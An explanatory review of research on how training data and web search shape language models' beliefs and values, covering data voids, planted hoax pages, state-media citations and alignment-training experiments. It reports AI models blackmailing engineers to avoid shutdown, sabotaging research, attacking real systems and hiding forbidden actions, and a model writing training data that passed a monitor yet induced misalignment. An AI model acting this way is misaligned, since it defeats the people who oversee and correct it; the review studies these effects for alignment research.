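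Ye and colleagues then used several automated methods to search for more ordinary-looking datasets that caused one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. They collected 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 examples. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets predicted the side effects correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An advanced language model was right 86% of the time. These results show that reading a small dataset is an unreliable way to rule out side effects. They don't show how common such effects are, because the search selected datasets that had them.

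Training on even one text can affect a model's answers to other questions. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short texts, many of them false or strange, and trained models on each one separately. One text said that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

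The researchers measured this spread by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging over prompts on the same theme. The effect was strong mainly when the keyword's initial probability was below one in a thousand. This pattern was already clear after three exposures spaced 20 training batches apart. It was much weaker on unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs. A ratio can exaggerate the practical effect, since a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but remains rare.

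A surprising word in a training text spreads more widely to a model's answers to related prompts, but an implausible claim is harder to implant as a stable belief. Sun and colleagues reduced the spread by rewriting a text so that it introduced the surprising idea in smaller steps. This lowered the median score for spread by 75% in PaLM 2, a Google model, and by about 50% in two others, and the models still learned the original text.

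Whether a document has narrow or broad effects may depend on what it reveals about its writer. An archaic bird name is evidence of when the writer lived, and a partisan answer about race is evidence of the writer's politics. A sourced sentence about a supermarket's eggs is mostly evidence about the supermarket. A model that learns to imitate a kind of writer will change its answers on many topics, but learning a fact about a company need not have that effect. This explanation would also fit the finding that open moral judgements shifted models more than neutral descriptions did, though none of these studies tested it directly.

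Small fine-tuning experiments may also exaggerate how far an effect spreads. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly trained models with their original versions. The differences in their internal activity revealed the subject of the training, even on unrelated text. Models trained on cake-baking documents, for example, showed traces of cooking vocabulary. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed these traces. Pretraining data already contains this mixture, so a few pages of advocacy would probably have a narrower effect there than in a fine-tuning run that contains little else.

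## Does web search reduce the dependence on a few sources?

A chatbot with web search can answer from pages that were not in its model's training data, or that appeared there too rarely for the model to learn them. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval makes a model's accuracy depend less on how many training documents mention a fact. But the chatbot reads only a few pages for each question, and on a thinly documented topic those pages may all come from one publisher.

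### How a chatbot answers with search

When a chatbot searches the web, it usually turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine ranks the pages in its index, and the chatbot's software adds text from some of the highest-ranked ones to the prompt. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) built a simple version of this process in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. For each topic, they took 20 pages from a Google search and split them into paragraphs. Their software then added the paragraphs closest in meaning to the user's prompt, up to 1,000 tokens, or about half the length of a typical page in their search results.

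Search ranking can give a planted page more influence than its share of the pages on a topic. Suppose 10,000 pages discuss a topic, a publisher has planted six of them, and the software reads five. If it picked those five at random, the chance of reading any planted page would be 1 − 0.9994^5, or about 0.3%. But search engines rank pages, and a publisher who gets one page into the top five supplies a fifth of the text that the model reads. If the six planted pages are the only ones on the topic, the publisher supplies all of the text.

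The second case is a data void, a search topic with few or no reliable pages, so searches return whatever someone publishes. Researchers first used the term for ordinary search engines. A user reading search results can at least see that the only match is an odd personal website, whereas a chatbot may restate the site's claims confidently.

### The hot dog page

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to his BBC article. The claim must have reached the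 AI answers through search, because companies don't train and release new models within a day of a page's publication.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page that named herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still called Germain the champion. Germain thinks the main reason is that other pages now covered the subject, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. A single failed attempt is weak evidence, but it fits the counting model, because her page had to compete with several others while his had been the only one on its topic.

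The publicity also changed some answers. When Gizmodo later asked ChatGPT about the subject, it first listed well-known technology reporters. With more prompting, it mentioned Germain's title, but traced it to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to his page and the follow-ups. The correction did not extend to another of his made-up stories, a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for these officers during the interview, Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist.

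Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, ChatGPT cited a list in which a company ranked itself first.

### An invented disease

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They mentioned it in a blog post and described it in two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The hoax was obvious. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", his university does not exist, and the text says the entire paper is made up.

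*Nature* reported the case in April 2026. A year earlier, according to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT might have suggested bixonimania as a possible cause to a user who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Each detail she added left fewer real conditions that matched, so the planted pages had less competition.

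It is unclear whether the chatbots got the bixonimania claim from training or from search. Osmanovic Thunström designed the test to reach training data through Common Crawl, but she also notes that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. She says they picked up the blog text and preprints immediately, which suggests search. The experiments on repetition also make it doubtful that a large model would learn about a disease from so few mentions. However, a model that trained on the pages months later could have given the same answers. To settle this, someone would have had to ask the same models about bixonimania with search turned off.

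A peer-reviewed journal article later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the models treat the disease as more credible. A chatbot that searched the web after that could find both the article and the preprints, which would look like separate sources although they all came from the same invention.

### How search errors differ from training errors

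Search spreads a false claim faster than training does, but it also makes the claim easier to find and correct. Germain's page reached users in less than a day, while a training document has no effect until a developer collects it, trains a model on it and releases the model. A chatbot that searches can link to the page it used, so a reader can check the page in a minute. Tracing a claim learned in training requires the attribution methods described earlier, which give only estimates. If the publisher deletes or corrects the page, the next search can return a different answer, whereas a model that learned the claim in training keeps it until further training changes it.

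These advantages are smaller in practice. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) cites an estimate that users click about one in twenty links in AI answers. According to Germain, the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the information. Deleting a page also doesn't remove its copies, and a page that leads to a wrong search-based answer may later end up in a model's training data.

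### Did Russia flood the web or fill a void?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish tens of thousands of pro-Kremlin articles a week. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. It described the network as an attempt at "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with claims so that language models will learn or retrieve them.

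*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation against a simpler one, that chatbots cite such sites when they find nothing better. On 22 April 2025, the researchers gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five matched very specific stories that appeared only on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

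Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the prompts that matched Pravda stories. None came from the three broad claims, though about eight would have if the type of prompt had made no difference. Four of the 34 answers used the Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but about a third treated the site as one side of conflicting reports. Only one told the user that a Pravda site was itself a source of disinformation.

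Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own sample is small, because the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts. The false answers are harder to explain than the citations. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, whereas nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. In 17 of the false answers, the chatbot did not cite a Pravda link as support, so those claims may have come from other websites or from training data, or the model may have made them up. The researchers think invention is unlikely, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none produced a fake web address.

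In *AI and Data Voids*, published a few months before the audit, Sadeghi (2025) defends NewsGuard's opposing view that flooding and data voids work together. She describes a January 2025 story about a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen, whom a Russian strike had supposedly killed in Ukraine. The name had previously appeared online mainly in connection with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States. Denmark's military denied the story, but several chatbots repeated it. By contrast, journalists covered the massacre in Bucha extensively in many languages, and every chatbot NewsGuard tested except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia.

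Both sides therefore agree that false claims get through mainly where reliable coverage is thin, but they disagree about whether anyone is deliberately targeting those gaps. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. But a network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week can fill data voids without targeting them, because some of its articles will be the only ones on their subject.

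A newer NewsGuard audit, from May 2025, suggests that blocking the network would not be enough. Some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites by then, but they still repeated the same claims and cited other unreliable Russian sources. NewsGuard sells a product that helps AI companies filter such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Sadeghi also reports tests by others in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues used only English prompts, so it could not have detected this.

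### Which news outlets do chatbots cite?

Researchers can also measure how many outlets a chatbot relies on. Carragher and Carley matched 9,761 news websites to their owners and compared each site's share of visits with its share of citations in AI answers. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. If five outlets each receive 20% of visits, the index for visits is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If a chatbot gives one of them 60% of its citations and the others 10% each, the index for citations is 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized outlets that would produce the same concentration, which in this example is 5 for visits and 2.5 for citations.

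In all five systems tested on mostly English questions, citations were more concentrated than visits. In the median country, the concentration index for citations was 1.23 times the index for visits with Grok and 2.08 times with Gemini. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a chatbot cites only a few pages in each answer. Asking a second chatbot also adds less variety than one might expect. The correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets was 0.65, compared with about 0.26 if all they shared were a tendency to cite popular outlets.

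Waight and colleagues had found that models favour governments with little press freedom more in those countries' own languages. Carragher and Carley then checked whether citations of state-controlled outlets follow the same pattern. They used AI Search Arena, a collection of real users' questions to search-enabled chatbots, about 40% of them in languages other than English. When users asked in their national language, the chatbots cited their country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's outlets when people asked in that country's language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

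The figure of 1.65 reflects how rarely chatbots cited the matching commercial outlets relative to their traffic (0.61 times), since they cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to theirs (1.01 times). Commercial outlets may have more paywalls or block more crawlers, which would produce the same gap without any preference for state media, but the study did not test this.

The gap between languages comes mainly from Russia and China. Questions in Russian drew 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Chinese drew 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. In the ten countries where the researchers could compare citations with traffic, state outlets' share of citations was higher than their share of traffic in seven and lower in three, which is no clear evidence of a general pattern. No system favored state-controlled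 outlets on the mostly English questions. Carragher and Carley describe their findings about AI as hypotheses for later studies to test.

### State media in the prompt

A citation shows which page a chatbot linked to, but not whether the page changed its answer. Li and colleagues tested whether articles change models' answers about disputed territories, on which state media often take opposite sides. For example, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia annexed it. The researchers asked four models which country each of 251 territories belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. Before each question, the prompt contained articles from state media, articles from Wikipedia, or no articles.

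They measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia. Adding state media articles lowered accuracy in eight of 16 combinations of model and source, raised it in two and made little difference in the other six. Adding Wikipedia articles raised accuracy in seven of eight combinations, but this comparison favours Wikipedia because it was both the source and the answer key. The state media results are more informative, though an answer about a disputed territory can differ from Wikipedia's without being wrong.

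The number of governments whose media appeared in the prompt also mattered. In one version, a question in Russian came only with Russian state media. In another, the software searched the state media of all the claimant countries. With the pooled sources, every model's answers agreed more often across languages and showed less bias towards particular claimants. But these answers also matched Wikipedia least often, so they were no more accurate by that standard.

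Answers diverged most when each question came with articles that one government had published in English for foreign readers. Li and colleagues suggest that these articles may be more partisan than those for domestic readers, or that models may follow English text more readily. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. All four models are from 2024, so current ones may handle conflicting articles better.

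### Does retrieval widen the range of claims?

On better-documented topics, retrieval can make a model's answers more varied. Wright and colleagues asked 27 models to write about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts for each. They split the answers into almost 70 million individual claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If *p* is a group's share of all claims on a topic, the diversity score is

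exp(−sum of *p* ln *p* over all groups).

Ten equally common claims score 10. If one claim makes up 91% of the total and the other nine make up 1% each, the score is about 1.65, because nearly every answer repeats the same claim.

Models relying only on their training scored about 1,055 on average for the range of claims they conveyed. Web search raised that average by about 739, or 70%. The 20 Google pages scored roughly 2,370, although that estimate is imprecise. So the models conveyed a wider range of claims with search than without it, but a narrower range than a person could find by reading the pages. Larger models conveyed less varied claims than smaller ones, so using a larger model does not make up for having too few sources.

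Retrieval raised the diversity of answers more for topics connected with the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those connected with other countries. The increase was larger for countries whose topics had more diverse search results (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, which may have left out local pages about some countries. Retrieval would probably help less on a thinly documented topic, because its search results contain fewer different claims. The study did not test this directly, because all its topics had reasonably well-developed English Wikipedia pages.

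The score also describes 200 answers together, but most users read only one. Wright and colleagues shuffled the relevant paragraphs so that different prompts would receive different ones. A commercial chatbot that retrieves the same top pages for everyone may produce less variety. A high score doesn't guarantee quality, because false claims add as much diversity as true ones.

### When search helps and when it narrows

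Search helps most when a reliable page contains information the model never learned. Suppose a user asks how many farmed salmon died in Norway last year. If a public agency has published the figure, that one page is enough, and it is a better basis for an answer than older reports the model only partly learned. The answer still depends on a single source, but the user can see which one.

The user might then ask whether salmon farming is cruel. The model may have trained on thousands of relevant pages, but when it searches, it reads only five. If campaign groups or salmon companies know how to rank well in search results, the answer could lean towards them more than it would have without search. Search narrows the evidence in this case, and a developer could detect this by comparing the model's answers with search on and off.

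An advocacy group and a trade association may have written almost everything about whether farmers should stun shrimp before slaughter. Search would then return pages from the same two publishers that supplied the training text, so it would add no independent evidence. It could even strengthen their influence, because a page that appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn from it can still determine the answer when it is in the prompt. None of the studies of search described here tested moral questions like these, so the last two cases are predictions.

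A chatbot could reduce the risk by checking who published the pages it found and telling the user when they all trace back to one or two sources. Google already shows warnings on some searches that hit a data void, though inconsistently, and Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass these warnings on to chatbots. Checking publishers would have worked well for the hot dog page, which had a single source, but less well for bixonimania once the journal article appeared, because the software would have counted more than one publisher.

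## What keeps a model's values stable where training text is thin?

Developers can't write a training example for every moral question a user might ask. Post-training covers the common cases, which probably don't include whether farmers should stun shrimp before slaughter. To answer that question, the model has to apply general principles from post-training or rely on its pretraining text about shrimp, which may come from only two publishers.

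### What each account predicts

If a model applies the principles it learned in post-training to new topics, changing those principles should change its answer about shrimp, even though no post-training example mentions shrimp. Adding or removing a few pages about shrimp in the pretraining text should make little difference, and the model should answer much the same in Finnish as in English. If the model relies on pretraining text instead, those few pages should change the answer a lot, and the answer may vary with language and wording.

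A direct test would train four models, one for each combination of two sets of shrimp pages and two versions of post-training, the second of which adds a principle about avoidable suffering. If swapping the pages changed the share of answers in favour of stunning by 30 percentage points without the principle but only 5 points with it, the answers of models trained on the principle would depend mostly on the principle rather than the pages. If the change were still 30 points with the principle, those models would still be relying on the pages, even if they could recite the principle well.

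None of the studies below ran this experiment. Most of them also concern situations that were rare only in post-training, such as an AI facing shutdown, which is common in science fiction, whereas shrimp slaughter is rare in pretraining too.

### Training on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they now think this happened largely because safety training left a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats, whereas the tests had the model using tools on its own. They also considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills. But further reinforcement learning made the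 models behave better, which would be odd if that training were the cause.

In one scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of the safety training had apparently affected only how the model behaved as a character called Claude.

The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

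| Added training | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the assistant explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples resembled the test least and needed the fewest tokens. In the last step of producing them, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, so the examples' subject matter can't explain their effect. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere, so it mainly made the problem harder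 to detect.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

This is good evidence that principles can carry over to unfamiliar situations. But the three scenarios involve acts that almost everyone condemns, and models may respond differently to a contested question about shrimp. The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they could describe Claude's views without fully adopting them. This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

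Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two assessments are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training methods carry over much better than others on the tests they chose, while Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out, at a time when models were doing new kinds of work.

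OpenAI similarly reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios about traits such as truthfulness improved its models on a broad range of alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

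### Documents about how AI behaves

Little was written about how AI assistants behave until chatbots became common, and much of the older text was fiction. The subject is no longer thinly documented. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) searched their pretraining data using a broad list of AI-related terms, which flagged 9.3% of the documents. But text in which an AI considers a harmful act and decides against it may still be scarce.

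Writing about language models can change how later models behave. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models pretrained before Anthropic published its blackmail study, because a later model could have learned the scenario from the study.

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their text about AI. One trained on ordinary web data, and another on the same data with documents flagged as being about AI removed. Two more trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a set of scenarios. They had written synthetic documents for some of these scenarios but not the others.

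| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The gain from the positive documents extended to scenarios that none of them matched, and it persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The documents also worked when added only in the last 1% of training. A model given 500 million tokens of them at that stage chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given about ten times as many tokens throughout training.

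Harmful documents had less lasting influence. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI misbehaved less often than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

The positive documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by two to four points. The researchers generated many of these documents, about 2,800 for each matched scenario, but all the synthetic text came from only six language models. They pretrained each variant only once because a run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

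### When later training disagrees

A model can quickly lose a value it learned from documents when later examples contradict it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. During midtraining, a stage of next-token training between pretraining and post-training, some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive to follow.

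When the two motives later conflicted, a model with 190 million tokens of charter training followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. A similar change in the opposite direction cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. The charter-trained models still endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so interviewing them would not have revealed the change.

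Baines and colleagues also tested whether models followed rules that were described in midtraining documents but not demonstrated in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced midtraining documents that showed the two rules in use with general descriptions of the rules. A developer may have only a general description to offer on a rare moral question.

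The 2% result is less dramatic than it looks. The conflicting examples came last and had the same format as the test, which gave them an advantage over earlier documents. The charter was also invented, so nothing else in pretraining supported it, whereas a great deal of human writing supports a principle against cruelty. The researchers also acknowledge that frontier companies may train their models differently.

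In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the later training mostly pushed in the same direction as the documents. Later training is more likely not to address a thinly documented question at all, and even unrelated training may weaken what the documents taught. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but this advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The initial comparison favoured the documents, which supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The same Gemini model also wrote the documents and graded the answers, so its grades may have favoured answers that argued the way it does.

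### Moving a belief between checkpoints

A developer who adds documents before post-training has to repeat post-training every time the documents change. Developers usually avoid this by training the finished model on the documents, but that can damage unrelated beliefs and preferences. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) proposes grafting, a way to get the effect of adding documents before post-training with less compute.

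They train the pretrained model on the documents, record the change in its parameters, and add that change to the finished model. If *θ*_base and *θ*_post are the parameters before and after post-training and Δ is the change from the documents, the result is

*θ*_post + Δ = *θ*_base + Δ + (*θ*_post − *θ*_base).

The right-hand side is the pretrained model plus two separate changes, one from the documents and one from the existing post-training. Running the stages in order would let the first change affect the second, so grafting is an approximation.

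The shortcut can have strange side effects. After the researchers trained a finished Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about invented companies and people, it gave Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real. The grafted model gave it 18%, and the original model gave it 3%.

The shortcut also made the model's preferences less definite. Nutter and colleagues estimated the probability *P* that a model would choose one item over another, across 500 items, and averaged |2*P* − 1| over the pairs. A 90% preference contributes 0.8 to this average and a 55% preference contributes 0.1. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 84.8 to 41.6 with the shortcut and to 73.3 with grafting. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, the score fell from 67.7 to 56.8 with the shortcut and to 63.4 with grafting.

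Grafting can also produce the intended behaviour less strongly than direct training does. On a scale measuring how strongly Llama showed the behaviours described in the documents, the original model scored 27.2, the grafted one 42.5 and the directly trained one 74.6. A developer using documents to fill a gap in a model's values should therefore test unrelated beliefs and preferences as well as the new value.

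### Repeating and rephrasing scarce sources

If a model has learned nothing from the few documents on a topic, the simplest remedy is to repeat them or restate their claims briefly. Gu and colleagues, who found a frequency threshold for learning facts, greatly improved recall this way without harming the models' general abilities. The extra text is a small part of the data, so it adds little to training. They also warn that a small model may show no benefit from text that a larger one would learn, which makes trial runs on small models unreliable.

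Repeating documents makes the model better informed about a topic, but the information still comes from the same few sources. Suppose three of four documents support answer A, and the prior counts as ten documents split evenly between A and the alternative. In the counting model, A's share is (5 + 3)/14, or 57%. Repeating all four documents ten times raises it to (5 + 30)/50, or 70%, even though the copies add no evidence. Careful rephrasing has the same problem, because the new versions still rely on what the original authors wrote.

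### Adding authors and capping publishers

Adding text by independent authors directly reduces one publisher's share of the pages on a topic, but it is expensive. If one publisher wrote 80 of the 100 pages, other people would have to write 300 more to bring its share down to 20%. Machine-written pages are a poor substitute. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's template varied the institution, the field and the type of document, but one model wrote all of the pages from a single premise. The new pages also need to share the vocabulary and setting of the old ones, because otherwise a model can learn from the contrast to express a view only for particular prompts. None of these studies tested whether paying independent people to write about a neglected moral question changes a model's stance.

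A cap on each publisher's share costs less to arrange but throws text away. To limit one publisher to a fraction *c* of the documents when everyone else supplies *R*, a developer keeps

*cR* / (1 − *c*)

of that publisher's pages. Tumbuka has about 4,100 documents from religious sites and 260 from elsewhere. A cap of 50% would keep 260 of the religious ones, leaving 520 documents, or 12% of the corpus. The model would learn much less Tumbuka, and might answer moral questions in it with views taken from English.

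Applying the cap only to pages that take a position on the disputed question would waste less text, because the model could still learn the language from the rest. Someone would have to identify those pages, and web addresses are not enough, because wording can spread to other sites, as Chinese state wording did. No study here tested how a cap affects a model's values.

### Filtering and attribution audits

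In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering reduced misalignment much less than adding positive documents did, and doing both was no better than adding documents alone. They think the filtered model had seen too little about high-stakes decisions to recognise what was at stake. On a thinly documented question, removing one-sided pages may leave the model with nothing on the subject, so filtering suits fabricated text better than sincere but one-sided argument. Fabricated text can still get past screening, however. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that a Claude model with repeated access to a monitor wrote training data that passed the monitor and still made a small model misaligned.

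An attribution audit is expensive and identifies only documents that might be responsible, which a developer must then test by retraining. It is also a poor guide to which wording matters. *Assert, don't describe* first tried two attribution methods on pairs of passages that differed in one feature, but the noise was much larger than the differences within pairs.

Counting publishers before training is an easier first step. For each sensitive topic, a developer can search the corpus, group copies and translations, and list who wrote each distinct document. If the list has only two names, the topic is worth testing, although this does not prove that the model has adopted those writers' views.

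### Asking the same question in many ways

The cheapest way to test whether a model's values are stable is to ask it the same moral question in several languages and wordings and compare the answers. This requires no access to the training data. Tice and colleagues used eight versions of each prompt, combining four wordings with both orders of the answer options. Fifty questions in ten languages, with eight versions and ten samples of each, come to 40,000 short answers, which cost very little to generate compared with a training run. Paying fluent speakers to check that the translations preserve each question's meaning would probably cost more than generating the answers.

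How a model's answers vary across wordings and languages is more informative than their average. Suppose one model favours stunning shrimp in 68% to 72% of answers across English wordings and in 38% to 42% across Finnish ones. For another model, the share ranges from 35% to 75% in both languages. Both could average 55%. The steady difference between languages in the first model suggests that the training text in each language has shaped the answer, while the second model seems to have no stable answer.

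Some of the questions should be indirect. *Assert, don't describe* points out that people rarely ask a chatbot for its views on animal welfare. They ask about recipes, pets or fishing, where a stance can affect the advice without anyone noticing. Changing the AI's name in the prompt, as Kutasov and colleagues did, tests whether a value belongs to the model or only to its usual character.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, and they may all come from a single source whose view the model repeats in every language. A model's stated views are also weak evidence of how it will act. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the crew favored by the charter cost than the cheapest crew. Models without conflicting examples kept following the charter as the difference grew, while those with 2% conflicting examples increasingly abandoned it. A similar test for animal welfare could have a model plan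 menus as the higher-welfare option becomes more expensive.

A developer can also fine-tune copies of the model on a few hundred examples that support the opposite view. If this reverses the model's choices about shrimp but hardly affects its choices about dogs, its concern for shrimp is less robust. The shrimp and dog examples should match in number and format, because examples seen late in training and in the test's format have a stronger effect whatever their subject.

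### Who may write for models?

Because a few pages may matter on a neglected topic, some people have begun to write with models in mind. *Assert, don't describe* advises anyone whose text on animal welfare may end up in training data to assert a position instead of describing a scene neutrally. Supporters of such advocacy can point out that the volunteers who add animal-welfare material to Wikipedia cite sources and follow rules that let anyone challenge what they add. Without these volunteers, the remaining text would not be neutral, because companies and trade associations publish too. AI developers also write documents to shape their models' values, a practice Tice and colleagues recommend.

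Critics can reply that a developer choosing its own training data is responsible for the resulting model, whereas an outside campaign changes products whose makers and users never agreed to it. Wikipedia also depends on volunteers who maintain it for human readers. Even if every edit follows the rules on sourcing and tone, hundreds of accurate sentences about hens can make an encyclopedia's coverage of supermarkets lopsided. If opposing groups run their own campaigns, unpaid editors have to sort out the competing edits. Tice and colleagues concede that people with bad values could also use any method for shaping a model's values.

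An accurate, sourced addition that helps human readers seems acceptable even if its author also hopes to influence models. The site's editors can judge whether it belongs on the page, and the developer remains responsible for how much weight it gets in training. Inventing evidence is different, because on the open web it would mislead people as well as models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective in their synthetic documents, but such text does little harm in a labelled research dataset. Disclosure also matters because a campaign that publishes a list of its edits lets developers measure their effect and reduce their weight.
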